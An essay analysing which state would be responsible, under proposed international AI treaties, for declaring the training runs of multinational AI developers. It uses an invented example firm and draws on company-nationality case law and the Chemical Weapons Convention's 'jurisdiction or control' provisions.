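# Which state answers for a multinational AI developer's training runs under an international declaration duty

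## Declaring a training run when the developer works in several countries

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. Developers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the computers perform. Several proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI would require a declaration, or formal statement, to an international body for every run above a size threshold, usually before the run starts. Because treaties bind states, most of these proposals require each state to declare the runs of developers under its jurisdiction.

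The responsible state must ensure that a training run is declared, and it answers to the other parties if the declaration is missing or false. That state is easy to identify when a company has its registration, managers, researchers and computers in one country, but many AI developers are spread across several. A firm may have its legal seat in a country where none of its staff work, its management in a second country, its research team in a third and its computers in several more. Depending on how the agreement defines the link between a firm and a state, such a firm can have many responsible states or none.

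No state currently has an international duty to declare AI training runs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI, and finds in it no obligation aimed at general-purpose models. So far there are only a few drafts by research institutes and individual scholars. The best known, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The drafters present the text as an illustration and call themselves "not well-versed in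 international law", so a gap in it is not a serious fault, though negotiators would still have to fill it.

### What a declaration contains and what it is for

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) supports declarations because they would give governments earlier notice of training runs. Until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model (one among the largest yet trained) when the company announced it, or a little earlier if the company chose to tell them. By then the model exists and can be stolen. Nobody can reliably foresee what a model will be able to do, so regulators use the amount of computation as a stand-in for the risk. Belfield thinks the burden is small because only a few companies can afford runs of this size, they start one or two a year, and they already plan each one for a long time. He expects simple notice to grow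 into a risk assessment before the run and perhaps, later, into approval by a regulator.

Between rival states a declaration has a further use, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work out. Their procedure resembles an audit. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Verifiers test the register, for instance by running some of the listed workloads again in a facility that both sides trust. They then add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained and ask whether these would suffice for a forbidden run. The declaration is the claim under test here. If nobody files one, a perfectly lawful run leaves the same hole in the accounts as a secret one. (Much of this is still on paper: Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust a tall order, and they expect most of their methods to need years of development.)

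*Article IV* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the longest list of what a declaration must contain. The report to the proposed agency, the ISIA, includes all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency may monitor the run and request any further documents, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the finished model. It approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and it must be told of each change made. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, unless the agency has announced that it needs longer.

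MIRI published a stricter revision of the text in November 2025, as an appendix to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The report itself must now include the training data, silence no longer counts as consent, and American and Chinese inspectors on site at the training facility must both approve the run in writing.

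The declaration requires much more than a name and a number, so whoever files it must either hold the code, data and plans or have the power to get them from someone who does.

### Whose runs the drafts cover

Under Article IV of the web draft, each party must report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins. This duty covers "training runs conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". The parties prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, both for themselves and for any such entity. No one has to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

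Which state must declare a multinational's training run depends on the meaning of "conducted", "entity" and "jurisdiction". Article II of the web draft defines sixteen terms, including "training run" and FLOP, but none of these three. Scher and colleagues define twenty terms and leave out the same three. Their text uses notes in square brackets to mark where an annex would have to supply detail, such as what exactly counts as an AI chip. Article IV has one of these notes, on how the body would monitor a run, but none on jurisdiction.

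The rest of the November text is mixed evidence for what "jurisdiction" means. Under Article I, each party prevents the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions". If the two words mean different things, jurisdiction reaches beyond the border, and a state would have to report what its own companies do abroad. But in the same article "non-Party states and jurisdictions" are places, and the commentary also uses the word that way. Scher and colleagues can also assign a duty by physical location without using the word, as when they require the nation where a suspected site is present to give access for short-notice inspections. A lawyer could argue from this contrast that "within its jurisdiction" must mean something other than location, but I would not put much weight on the contrast in a text that its drafters expect others to rewrite.

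The only passage about a firm in several countries concerns the duty not to assist banned research, rather than the duty to declare training runs. The web draft's *Article VIII* sets out this duty and lists funding, hosting, supervising and supplying chips among the forms of assistance. In their notes on the revised version, Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long because they have in mind a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each of the three states must then stop the conduct that falls to it, and none can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

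The Article VIII solution works for a ban, because it does no harm if several states forbid the same project. It does not carry over to the reports required by Article IV. If three states each report the same run, the international body may end up with three entries, perhaps with three different totals, and Article IV provides no common reference number for matching them. Each state may also expect one of the others to file, in which case the run may go unreported.

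Because MIRI also published Scher and Thiergart's work, it may partly explain why the drafters left this open. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be involved in the major AI projects of the future, and they invite readers to think of the United States and China checking on each other. In that setting, nobody needs a rule to tell whose run it is. Scher and colleagues also focus on these two countries. In the second stage of their path towards a full agreement, the United States and China notify each other of major training runs, but nothing specifies which runs belong to which country.

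Under Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, each state declares the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips, with no separate duty to declare individual training runs. This avoids most of the trouble with company structure, since a building stands in one country whoever owns it. But a list of buildings does not show what the chips are doing, or whether chips in three countries are working on the same model. Miotti also has each state regulate developers who engage in dangerous activities "under said State Party's jurisdiction". Jurisdiction here applies to the activity, whereas in MIRI's Article IV it applies to the entity. If a company is registered in one country and active in another, the two phrasings can lead to different states.

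Belfield is more concrete than either. He asks how a government can ensure the safety of systems "trained within its territory, or by companies headquartered in its territory". Both tests are easy to apply. But because they are joined by "or", a firm with headquarters in one country and computers in another falls under two governments, and nothing in the wording ranks one above the other. He later describes an American rule under which US companies report large computing jobs that foreign customers run in their data centres, which would add a third link between a training run and a state.

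### Passing on, compelling and answering

Part of the confusion comes from the verb "report", which Article IV uses for three jobs. A state may have one of these jobs without the others.

A state's lightest task would be to pass the declaration on. A ministry receives the file from the developer, checks that it is complete and sends it to the international body. Almost any state could do this for almost any firm, including one that has only a registered address there. The state would need a secure channel and some trained staff.

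Compelling the firm to supply the file is harder. A state needs the power to make rules for the firm (legislative jurisdiction) and the power to make it obey them (enforcement jurisdiction). States often legislate for their own companies' conduct abroad, but their officers normally cannot cross a border to search an office or seize a server. Enforcement therefore depends on which of the firm's managers, staff, money and machines are within the state's reach. The information needed for an Article IV report may be held in different countries. The engineers have the code, senior managers know the plan and the budget, and the data centre operator, which may be an unrelated company that only rents out the machines, has the logs of chip use. A government can demand the information held by those within its borders, but has to rely on other governments or the firm's goodwill for the rest.

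A state must also answer if the declaration never comes or turns out to be false. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a party with a concern writes to the party it suspects, which must acknowledge the letter within 36 hours and clarify matters within five days. If that fails, the agreement's Executive Council can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage and even military action against projects aimed at superintelligence, and it presumes that aim wherever someone develops AI without authorisation and beyond the limits of Article IV. Because the consequences can be this serious, a party with a concern needs to know which state to write to.

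A single phrase in MIRI's wording assigns all three jobs to the same state. That is sensible for a firm with everything in one country. When a firm is spread across several countries, the wording can make a state answer for something it cannot compel, and a careful government would hesitate to agree to that. It can also leave the state that could easily compel the developer with no duty to do so.

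One clause in the web draft requires a party that discovers a training run above the designated thresholds to report and halt it, without limiting this duty to the party's own entities. The reporting duty makes sense for any state with good intelligence, but the duty to halt can only bind a state with some power over the firm or the machines, so it still raises the question of how far a state's jurisdiction extends.

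### Parent, subsidiary and branch

Company law adds another difficulty, because what the public calls "a company" is often dozens of companies. A parent company controls others, called subsidiaries, typically by holding most of the votes or appointing the directors. The parent and its subsidiaries form a corporate group, and the ultimate parent is the one that no other company controls.

A subsidiary is a separate legal person. It signs its own contracts, employs its own staff and owes its own debts, and it is usually formed under the law of the country where it works. A branch is only an office of an existing company. If a Dutch company opens a branch in Japan, the engineers there work for the Dutch company. If it sets up a subsidiary instead, they work for a Japanese company, though the office may look the same from outside.

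The difference between a subsidiary and a branch matters under Article IV because "entity" is not defined. On any reading, a Japanese subsidiary is an entity within Japan's jurisdiction. A Japanese branch of a Dutch company is not a separate entity. Japan has power over the branch's premises and staff, but the legal person conducting the run is Dutch. A group could therefore change which state is responsible for a run by changing an office's legal form, without moving any engineers or chips.

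"Conducted" is also unclear within a corporate group. The subsidiary whose staff write the code and start the run has a good claim to be conducting it, but so does a parent that decided on the run, pays for it and will own the model. Scher and colleagues mention a "model owner" in one article and the operator of a chip cluster in another, which suggests that they see these as different persons, but they do not say which of them conducts the run for the purposes of Article IV.

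### Four real developers

Google DeepMind began as DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, which Google bought in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own research group in California. The ultimate parent is Alphabet, a Delaware company headquartered in Mountain View, California. So a British laboratory does part of the work on models that an American group owns and sells. Google's December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest of them across more than one data centre.

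ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most scattered of the four. Its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the business grew up in Beijing and managers still run much of it from there. Its AI research division, Seed, has staff in China, Singapore and the United States. In June 2024, Malaysia's trade minister announced that ByteDance planned to spend about 10 billion ringgit on an AI centre in Malaysia. Under a rule based only on incorporation, questions about ByteDance's training runs would go to the Cayman Islands.

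Mistral AI is a French company headquartered in Paris. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, and CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI chips. The model was far too small to reach any threshold near 10^26 FLOP, but even a young company based in one country had obtained computing power abroad.

OpenAI is the simplest case because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its management and much of its research in San Francisco. However, it announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. After a reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft was its largest shareholder, with about 27% of the business, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, with about 26%, kept control because it appoints the board.

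The responsible state is therefore easier to identify for some developers than for others. For OpenAI, incorporation, headquarters and management all point to the United States, and only the location of the computers might point elsewhere. For ByteDance, the same tests point to two or three states. The parties would need a principle for choosing between states even if the treaty simply listed each company by name with a state beside it. Such a list could be short, since Belfield reckons that international governance can concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. It also has a partial precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which, according to a note to the web draft, named in a table the ships that its parties had to scrap. But companies, unlike warships, can reincorporate in another country, and the list would need a new entry for every new developer and a correction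 after every merger.

### The example firm

The example below uses an invented developer because real companies change and none of these four raises every difficulty at once. All the states in the table except State E are parties to an agreement that requires every run above 10^26 FLOP to be declared.

| State | What the firm has there | Party? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Incorporation of the parent, with only a registered office (an official address for letters) | Yes |
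| B | Management of the parent | Yes |
| C | A subsidiary, incorporated there, whose staff design and start the run; rented computers that perform 0.2×10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| D | Rented computers that perform 0.9×10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| E | Rented computers that perform 0.9×10^26 FLOP | No |
| F | A holding company that owns exactly 50% of the parent but does not control it | Yes |
| G | Customers who buy the finished model | Yes |

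The run uses 2×10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold of 10^26. The example borrows the wording of Article IV but not its numbers, because MIRI's limits would require the parties to prohibit the run. In September 2024, Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The figure appeared in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the whole run would occupy about 23,000 such chips for 100 days, and State D's share would occupy about 10,500. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips, so the government of State D is likely to know that the building exists. It may well not know that a customer is using the building for part of a much larger run.

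On a generous reading, the phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" covers the parent both in State A, where it is incorporated, and in State B, where its managers sit. It also covers the subsidiary in State C. State D has no group company on its territory, but it has power over the machines and whoever operates them. State G can make rules for firms that sell to its citizens, and might argue that this brings the developer within its jurisdiction too. State F has the weakest claim, since a shareholder without control does not conduct the training run, though some ownership rules apply from exactly 50 percent.

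On a narrow reading of the duty, each of these governments can decline in good faith to declare the run. State A can say that nobody there has ever operated a computer for the firm. State B can say that a separate company in State C carries out the run. State C can say that its subsidiary takes orders from State B and that only a tenth of the computation happens in its territory. State D counts 0.9×10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold. State E has made no commitment to declare training runs.

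Whether State D may count in this way depends on what the threshold applies to. MIRI defines a training run as a computational process that adjusts a model's parameters and doesn't mention place, so the better reading is that all the shares form one run and the threshold applies to their total. But State D can apply that reading only if it learns of the other shares. If the parties pooled what they found on their own territory, States C and D would arrive at 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is enough to cross the threshold but 0.9×10^26 below the true total. The people who planned the run, in States B and C, have the full figure.

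## Incorporation as the test of a company's nationality

On a narrow reading of the duty, no government has to declare the example firm's run. An agreement could close this gap by making each company's state of nationality responsible for its runs. By default, international law treats a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated, meaning registered as a legal person under that state's law. However, this rule grew out of disputes about injured investors, and only part of it suits a duty to declare.

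### The Barcelona Traction case

The leading authority is *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), in which the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Belgium and Spain over a Canadian company. Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911, and its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity before the Spanish Civil War. Belgium said that Belgians owned 88% of the company's shares. The company stopped paying interest on its bonds during the war, and Spain later refused it the foreign currency it needed to resume payments on its sterling debt. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of the bonds persuaded a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt. The trustees in bankruptcy cancelled the subsidiaries' shares held abroad, issued new ones in Spain and auctioned them. By June 1952 a new Spanish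 company controlled the whole business.

Canada protested to Spain for several years and then stopped. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the Belgian shareholders. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one because it held that Belgium had no right to bring it. The Court did not decide whether Spain had treated the company lawfully.

The Court started from the company law that most countries share, which treats a company and its shareholders as separate persons with separate rights. When a government seizes a company's property, the shareholders lose money, but the government infringes the company's right, not theirs. Only the company's own state can therefore complain to that government. Under the traditional rule, this is the state under whose law the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office. Barcelona Traction was incorporated under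 Canadian law and had its registered office in Canada.

Some governments had required more than incorporation before they would protect a company, such as management in the country or a substantial shareholding by their nationals. The Court found that no such test of a "genuine connection" was generally accepted. But it also listed the company's other links with Canada, where it had held board meetings for many years, kept its accounts and share register, and was listed in the tax records. The Court did not have to decide which state could act for a company whose only link to a state is its registration, as with the example firm's parent in State A.

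The Court also warned that letting every shareholder's state act would create confusion in practice. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, and in principle the owner of 1% has the same claim to protection as the owner of 90%. A declaration duty that followed shareholdings would create the same confusion, because a sale on the stock exchange during a training run could change the responsible state.

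### A right to protect and a duty to declare

The judgment concerned diplomatic protection, which the International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006) define as one state invoking another's responsibility for a wrongful injury to the first state's national. A state may choose not to exercise this right. Canada dropped the matter for reasons it never fully explained, and the International Court of Justice saw nothing wrong in that. Because Canada had no obligation to act, the judges rejected the idea that its silence had created a gap for Belgium to fill. Under a declaration duty, however, State A would be in breach if it stayed silent as Canada did, and the run would go undeclared.

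The Court observed that founders who incorporate abroad usually want tax or other advantages, and it thought it fair that they accept the risk of weak protection from that state in return. A company that picks an inattentive state harms mainly itself. Under a declaration duty for training runs, however, the developer may benefit from the state's inattention, while other countries bear the risk from a model they never heard about.

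The facts also show that a company's state of nationality can have little power over what happens to it. Canada, as the company's state, could send diplomatic notes and propose arbitration, but Spain did not respond to the proposal. The power stations and offices were in Spain, and Spanish authorities transferred the business to new owners. In the example, States C and D are closer to Spain's position than State A is.

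### Looking behind the company

National courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and the people who own or run it, which lawyers call lifting or piercing the corporate veil. The International Court of Justice noted that courts do this to deal with fraud, protect creditors and stop companies from evading legal obligations. It accepted that the veil could also be lifted in exceptional cases under international law, and recalled that governments at war had looked behind companies to find enemy owners. It declined to lift the veil for Barcelona Traction's Belgian shareholders, partly because the company still existed in law and a manager appointed by the Canadian courts could act for it.

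Evasion is the ground that matters most for training runs. The example firm could form a new company in State E, which is outside the agreement, and have that company conduct the run solely so that no party must declare it. The parties could argue that they may ignore the new company and treat the parent as the developer. But they would first have to discover the arrangement and prove its purpose, and by then the run might be over, although the declaration was due before it began. Even if they succeeded, they would still need to decide which state answers for the parent.

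### The exception in Article 9

The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts statements of international law. Its draft articles are not a treaty, but Article 9 contains the most careful attempt to deal with a company that is registered in one country and run from another. Its first sentence gives the company the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated. The second makes an exception for companies that meet all of these conditions:

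1. Nationals of another state or states control the company.
2. The company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
3. The seat of management and the financial control of the company are both in another state.

If all three conditions hold, that other state becomes the state of nationality. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that most countries require a registered office on their territory, even if it is "a mere sham", so the second half of the *Barcelona Traction* rule adds little. The Commission also explains the exception on the ground that a state with only the thinnest connection to a company will seldom be prepared to act for it, and this reason applies even more strongly to declarations.

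It is uncertain whether the example firm's parent meets the first condition. State F's holding company owns half of the shares but does not control the parent, so this depends on who owns the other half and how they vote. Foreigners from several countries can meet the condition together, because Article 9 refers to nationals of another "State or States". If State A's own nationals had control, the exception would not apply.

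The second condition is easy. The parent has only an address for letters in State A, which is not substantial business.

The third condition is the hardest to apply because the commentary does not define financial control. The company's seat of management is in State B. If financial control means authority over the budget and the accounts, the managers in State B probably have it, and State B becomes the state of nationality. If it means the power of those who supply the money, it may be in State F or elsewhere. The commentary explicitly provides that the state of incorporation remains the state of nationality when management and financial control are in different states. State A would then remain responsible, even though the company has only a registered office there.

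The exception therefore works best for a company that has moved its actual operations to one other country, and is least useful for a company spread over many countries, which is the kind that needs it. A company could also avoid the exception by moving its finance department from State B to a third country. But Article 9 never makes two states responsible at once, and the Commission designed it that way because it shared the Court's worry about competing claims.

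Lawyers disagreed about the exception. The International Law Commission's Special Rapporteur, who prepared the drafts, had urged it to keep incorporation as the test. Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, argue against Article 9 and read *Barcelona Traction* as making incorporation alone decisive. The Commission instead took the Court's list of Canadian links in that judgment as a sign that registration might not be enough.

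### Branches and subsidiaries abroad

Gestri (1991), in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, applies the rule to regulation rather than protection, asking when a state may make rules for what its companies do in other countries. The most widely accepted basis for such rules is nationality, which lets a state legislate for its nationals wherever they are.

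A foreign branch is part of the company that opened it, so it shares that company's nationality. A subsidiary is a separate legal person and has the nationality of the country where it was incorporated, even if the parent owns every share. Under the default rule, the example firm's laboratory therefore has the nationality of State C. If the laboratory were a branch instead, State A could require the parent to declare its runs. Gestri thought a treaty could safely require each state to control the companies incorporated under its law, including their foreign branches. But given a long series of quarrels with the United States, he expected resistance to any clause that reached foreign subsidiaries.

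From the 1950s the United States applied several trade embargoes to foreign companies under American control. Its rules on trade with China covered every person "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which they defined to include any company, wherever formed, that Americans owned or controlled. US sanctions on Cuba still use a similar definition. Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft uses a phrase close to the American one, "any entity within its jurisdiction", but does not define it. A government could read the phrase in the same way and claim authority over laboratories that other states regard as their own.

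The French case of Fruehauf tested the China rules in the 1960s. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary for law students, the French lorry maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France for export to China. Americans affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held most of Fruehauf-France's shares. In Gestri's account, the American government ordered the parent to stop the sale, and the parent passed the order on. Three French directors of the subsidiary went to court, which appointed an administrator who took temporary control of the company and carried out the contract. The American government then dropped its charges. A French court could replace the managers of a company in France despite an order from Washington.

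The dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline was much larger. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the companies' foreign affiliates and to foreign firms using American patents and licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982). Some of these firms had already signed contracts.

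European governments answered with counter-orders. Britain's trade minister, Peter Rees, told Parliament in July 1982 that he had objected in Washington to controls on non-American companies, and that his government had already made such an order on 30 June (Hansard, 1982). Britain and France forbade companies on their soil, including subsidiaries of American parents, to obey the American rules. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the rules "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction which are unlawful under international law". Gestri records that the protest relied on *Barcelona Traction*. The Europeans conceded that the case was about diplomatic protection, but argued that its test of nationality "reflects a general principle of international law".

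A Dutch court took a similar view in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). According to Quimbee, the French buyer had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, was the Dutch subsidiary of an American company. The court ordered Sensor to deliver. It reasoned that Sensor was Dutch because it was organised under Dutch law and had its registered office and real centre of administration in the Netherlands.

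*Sensor* is good authority for treating the example firm's laboratory as a State C company, since the laboratory's staff and registration are both there. It is less helpful for the parent, because the company in *Sensor* had its registered office and administration in the same country, as was very largely true in *Barcelona Traction*. Neither court had to choose between a State A and a State B.

Despite these disputes, a subsidiary may not always be beyond the reach of its parent's state. Gestri points out that Sweden and Denmark applied their own restrictions on investment in South Africa to foreign subsidiaries, and that European competition authorities have treated a parent and its subsidiary as a single economic unit. In those disputes, the United States was also acting alone, against the wishes of the countries where the subsidiaries worked, whereas parties to an AI agreement could consent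 to a different arrangement in advance. If they wanted the parent's state to declare a foreign subsidiary's run, they would have to write that into the agreement, because otherwise the subsidiary's own state has the better claim.

### The argument for the state of incorporation

The case for making the state of incorporation declare training runs has four premises:

1. All parties must be able to tell in advance which single state answers for a company's runs.
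2. Every company has one state of incorporation, and anyone can look it up.
3. That state may make rules for the company's conduct anywhere in the world.
4. That state can make the company obey those rules.

If the premises are true, the state of incorporation has everything that a responsible state needs.

The first premise follows from the purpose of the duty, since a party with a concern must know where to write. The second is nearly true, and certainty is the rule's main attraction. A public register shows where a company was incorporated, so nobody has to decide where its real centre is or who controls it. But founders can register a company in one state and place its registered office in another, as a member of the International Law Commission pointed out. An agreement could avoid this difficulty by ignoring the registered office.

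The declaration duty would also need to fix the date on which a company's nationality is determined. According to the International Law Commission, a company changes its nationality only by re-forming or reincorporating in another state, which makes it a new legal person. Some national laws now let a company transfer its registration to another state and remain the same legal person. In either case, the state of incorporation on the day the run begins should stay responsible until the run ends.

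ByteDance's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory, so the United Kingdom would answer for it. But the United Kingdom would have to extend the agreement to the islands before the duty applied there.

The nationality principle solidly supports the third premise. One limit, which Gestri takes from the jurist Ian Brownlie, is that a state should not force its nationals abroad to break local law. Engineers at an AI developer's branch in State C could face this conflict if State A demanded the training code and State C treated it as a national secret. A good agreement would oblige all parties to permit the disclosures it requires.

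The fourth premise is the weak one. State A has some power over the parent, because the parent exists only through State A's law. The government could fine the parent or, in the last resort, dissolve it, which would be a serious threat because the parent owns the rest of the group. But the firm has no engineers in State A to question and no computers there to inspect. State A could pass on a file that the firm had prepared, but it would have no means of its own to discover that the FLOP total was false. The stronger penalties in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also work poorly against such a state. One of them is the surrender of AI hardware, and the firm keeps none in State A.

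A government that earns fees from registrations has a further reason to ask few questions. Founders can often form a company cheaply and in a few days, so they can choose a lenient state before the first training run. Moving an established parent is harder because it may require a shareholder vote and trigger taxes, but a group can leave the parent where it is and form a new subsidiary elsewhere. If the group picks a state outside the agreement, such as State E, no state is responsible under the rule.

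### State A or State C

For the example firm, the answer depends on which company must make the declaration. If the subsidiary that trains the model must make it, the incorporation test selects State C. This is a good result because the staff who designed the run are there, with the code and the full FLOP figure. The duty would cover the whole run, including the parts performed in States D and E, because it is tied to the company rather than to the location of the machines. State C would still need help to check the logs in those two countries, and State E would have no obligation to provide it.

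If the parent company is the declarant, the incorporation test makes State A responsible, because the parent is incorporated there. The managers in State B could still file an accurate declaration with the international body on time. But if they chose not to file, State A would answer for a training run it had little means of discovering.

Article IV does not define "conducted", so it supports either answer, and the firm's lawyers can influence which one applies. They might write a contract under which the parent conducts the run and the subsidiary supplies engineering services. The same people would still do the same work in State C, but responsibility would move to State A. An agreement that relies on incorporation must therefore define what it means for a company to conduct a run, and it should base that definition on facts a contract cannot easily change, such as who employs the people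 who start and supervise the computation.

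## "Jurisdiction or control" in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

A rule based on incorporation can leave State A responsible for the example firm's run, although the firm has only an address there. Arms control treaties mostly base duties on location instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 parties to declare civilian plants that handle or produce certain chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons. Both treaties use the words "jurisdiction" and "control", and negotiators who found MIRI's "any entity within its jurisdiction" too vague might well borrow those words. The effect would depend on which noun the words modified.

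### Territory, other places and nationals

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes "within its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". Here "jurisdiction or control" means a state's jurisdiction or control over a place. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, sets a separate duty for each possible link between a state and an activity.

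| Link to the state | What it covers | Duty under Article VII |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Land, internal waters, territorial sea | Prohibit people and companies there from doing what the treaty bans, and make it a crime |
| Other places under its jurisdiction | Ships and aircraft of its nationality | The same |
| Places under its control | Occupied territory, military bases abroad | Not permit the banned activities there |
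| Nationality | Its citizens, anywhere in the world | Extend its criminal law to them |

The treaty does not define "jurisdiction" or "control", so some of the table rests on interpretation. Gestri, writing in 1991 about a draft with nearly the same three paragraphs, was sure about ships and aircraft, because international law has long given the flag state authority over them. He was less sure about control, which seemed to him to mean actual power over a place, with or without legal title to it. He pointed to similar wording in the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

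If a developer did its training runs on chips aboard a ship at sea, the flag state would have the duty to declare them. If a state allowed a data centre inside its military base abroad, that state would have the duty because it controls the base. But the rented building in State D is an ordinary building on State D's territory, and no other state has jurisdiction over it or controls it, even though the tenant takes orders from managers in State B.

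The example firm's parent controls the laboratory in State C under company law, but that gives the government of State B no control over the premises. The phrase "jurisdiction or control" in the chemical treaty therefore does not make State B responsible for what happens there.

A paraphrase of the treaty can easily change the noun "place". A US government notice to American firms in the Federal Register (1999) describes the treaty's requirements as applying to "all entities under the jurisdiction and control of States Parties". This wording replaces "place" with "entities" and "or" with "and". The change does little harm in a summary for firms with plants in the United States. But if an AI agreement used the same wording, its parties would have to decide when a state controls an entity, and the chemical treaty would give them little help. A state-owned developer would be the clearest case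 of such control.

### Why the treaty leaves out companies abroad

Article VII(1)(a), on territory and other places under a state's jurisdiction, covers natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (such as companies). Paragraph (c), on conduct abroad, covers only "natural persons, possessing its nationality". A party must therefore make it a crime for its citizens to produce nerve gas in another country, but need not do the same for its companies.

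The negotiators knew about this gap. The chairman of the committee that drafted the treaty in Geneva held consultations on it, and a 1991 working paper, "Jurisdiction and control", recorded the results. According to Gestri, the delegations generally accepted that a state has authority over everyone on its territory. They disagreed about how far they were "able and/or willing" to enact criminal law for their nationals abroad, and the working paper expressly counted companies among those nationals. The 1990 draft had no provision on nationals abroad. The 1991 draft added paragraph (c), which covered only natural persons, and the final treaty kept that limit.

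The earlier disputes over American embargoes help explain why companies were harder to agree on, although even the American government had become more cautious about applying its laws abroad. In 1989 a senior State Department official, Reginald Bartholomew, seemed to rule out applying American sanctions law abroad to firms that helped other countries obtain chemical weapons. But the disputes explain only why the treaty leaves out foreign subsidiaries. The negotiators could still have covered companies incorporated in the state itself, as Gestri proposed.

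Earlier disputes had been about a state's right to regulate conduct abroad, whereas the chemical weapons negotiators were discussing a duty to do so. Gestri cites Koplow's *Long Arms and Chemical Arms* (1990), a law review article about the draft treaty, on this point. A duty changes states' incentives. Dahlitz observed in *Extra-Territoriality and Weapons Proliferation* (1992) that states usually try to accept as little responsibility as possible, but in arms control they often want more of it, because each benefits if the others are bound too.

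Gestri also considered whether anything other than nationality could support a duty to regulate conduct abroad:

- The protective principle lets a state punish acts abroad that threaten its security, such as espionage. States have not universally accepted it.
- The passive personality principle relies on harm to a state's own nationals. It is disputed, and Gestri thought it open to abuse.
- The universality principle lets every state act against a few crimes such as piracy and genocide. It was unavailable because customary law did not then forbid states to make chemical weapons.

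An AI agreement would be in much the same position. State G, where the customers are, might say that an undeclared model threatens its security, but other states could contest that claim. Customary international law does not forbid large training runs, so universal jurisdiction would not help either.

The gap matters more for some duties than for others. Gestri feared that companies would move banned work to states outside the treaty. He mentioned reports that firms in developing countries, particularly India, that were controlled by nationals of Western countries had sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other states. But companies act through people, and paragraph (c) covers a director or chemist who is a citizen of a party, wherever the plant is. States may also do more than the treaty requires. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, applies abroad to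 both British nationals and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom.

Criminal law for individuals is much less useful for enforcing declarations than for enforcing weapons bans. A prosecutor can look for the people who made nerve gas, but when no one declares a training run, the prosecutor must first show whose job it was to declare it, and that leads back to the company. Basing jurisdiction on staff nationality would also involve far too many states, since a laboratory in State C may employ citizens of twenty countries.

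### How many states have passed the law

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the chemical weapons treaty, counts the states that have extended their criminal law abroad. According to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 132 of the 193 parties (68%) had done so in full by 31 July 2025 and 9 had done so in part, leaving 52 with no such law on record 28 years after the treaty came into force. The number with full coverage was 131 a year earlier and 122 in 2013.

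The count relies on what governments report to the OPCW. In 2025, 136 of them answered its request for an update, and it generally kept the previous entry for the rest. The count also measures only the duty in paragraph (c). The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) defines a positive entry as a law that covers "natural persons" of the state's nationality, so the count does not show how many states also cover their companies, as Britain does.

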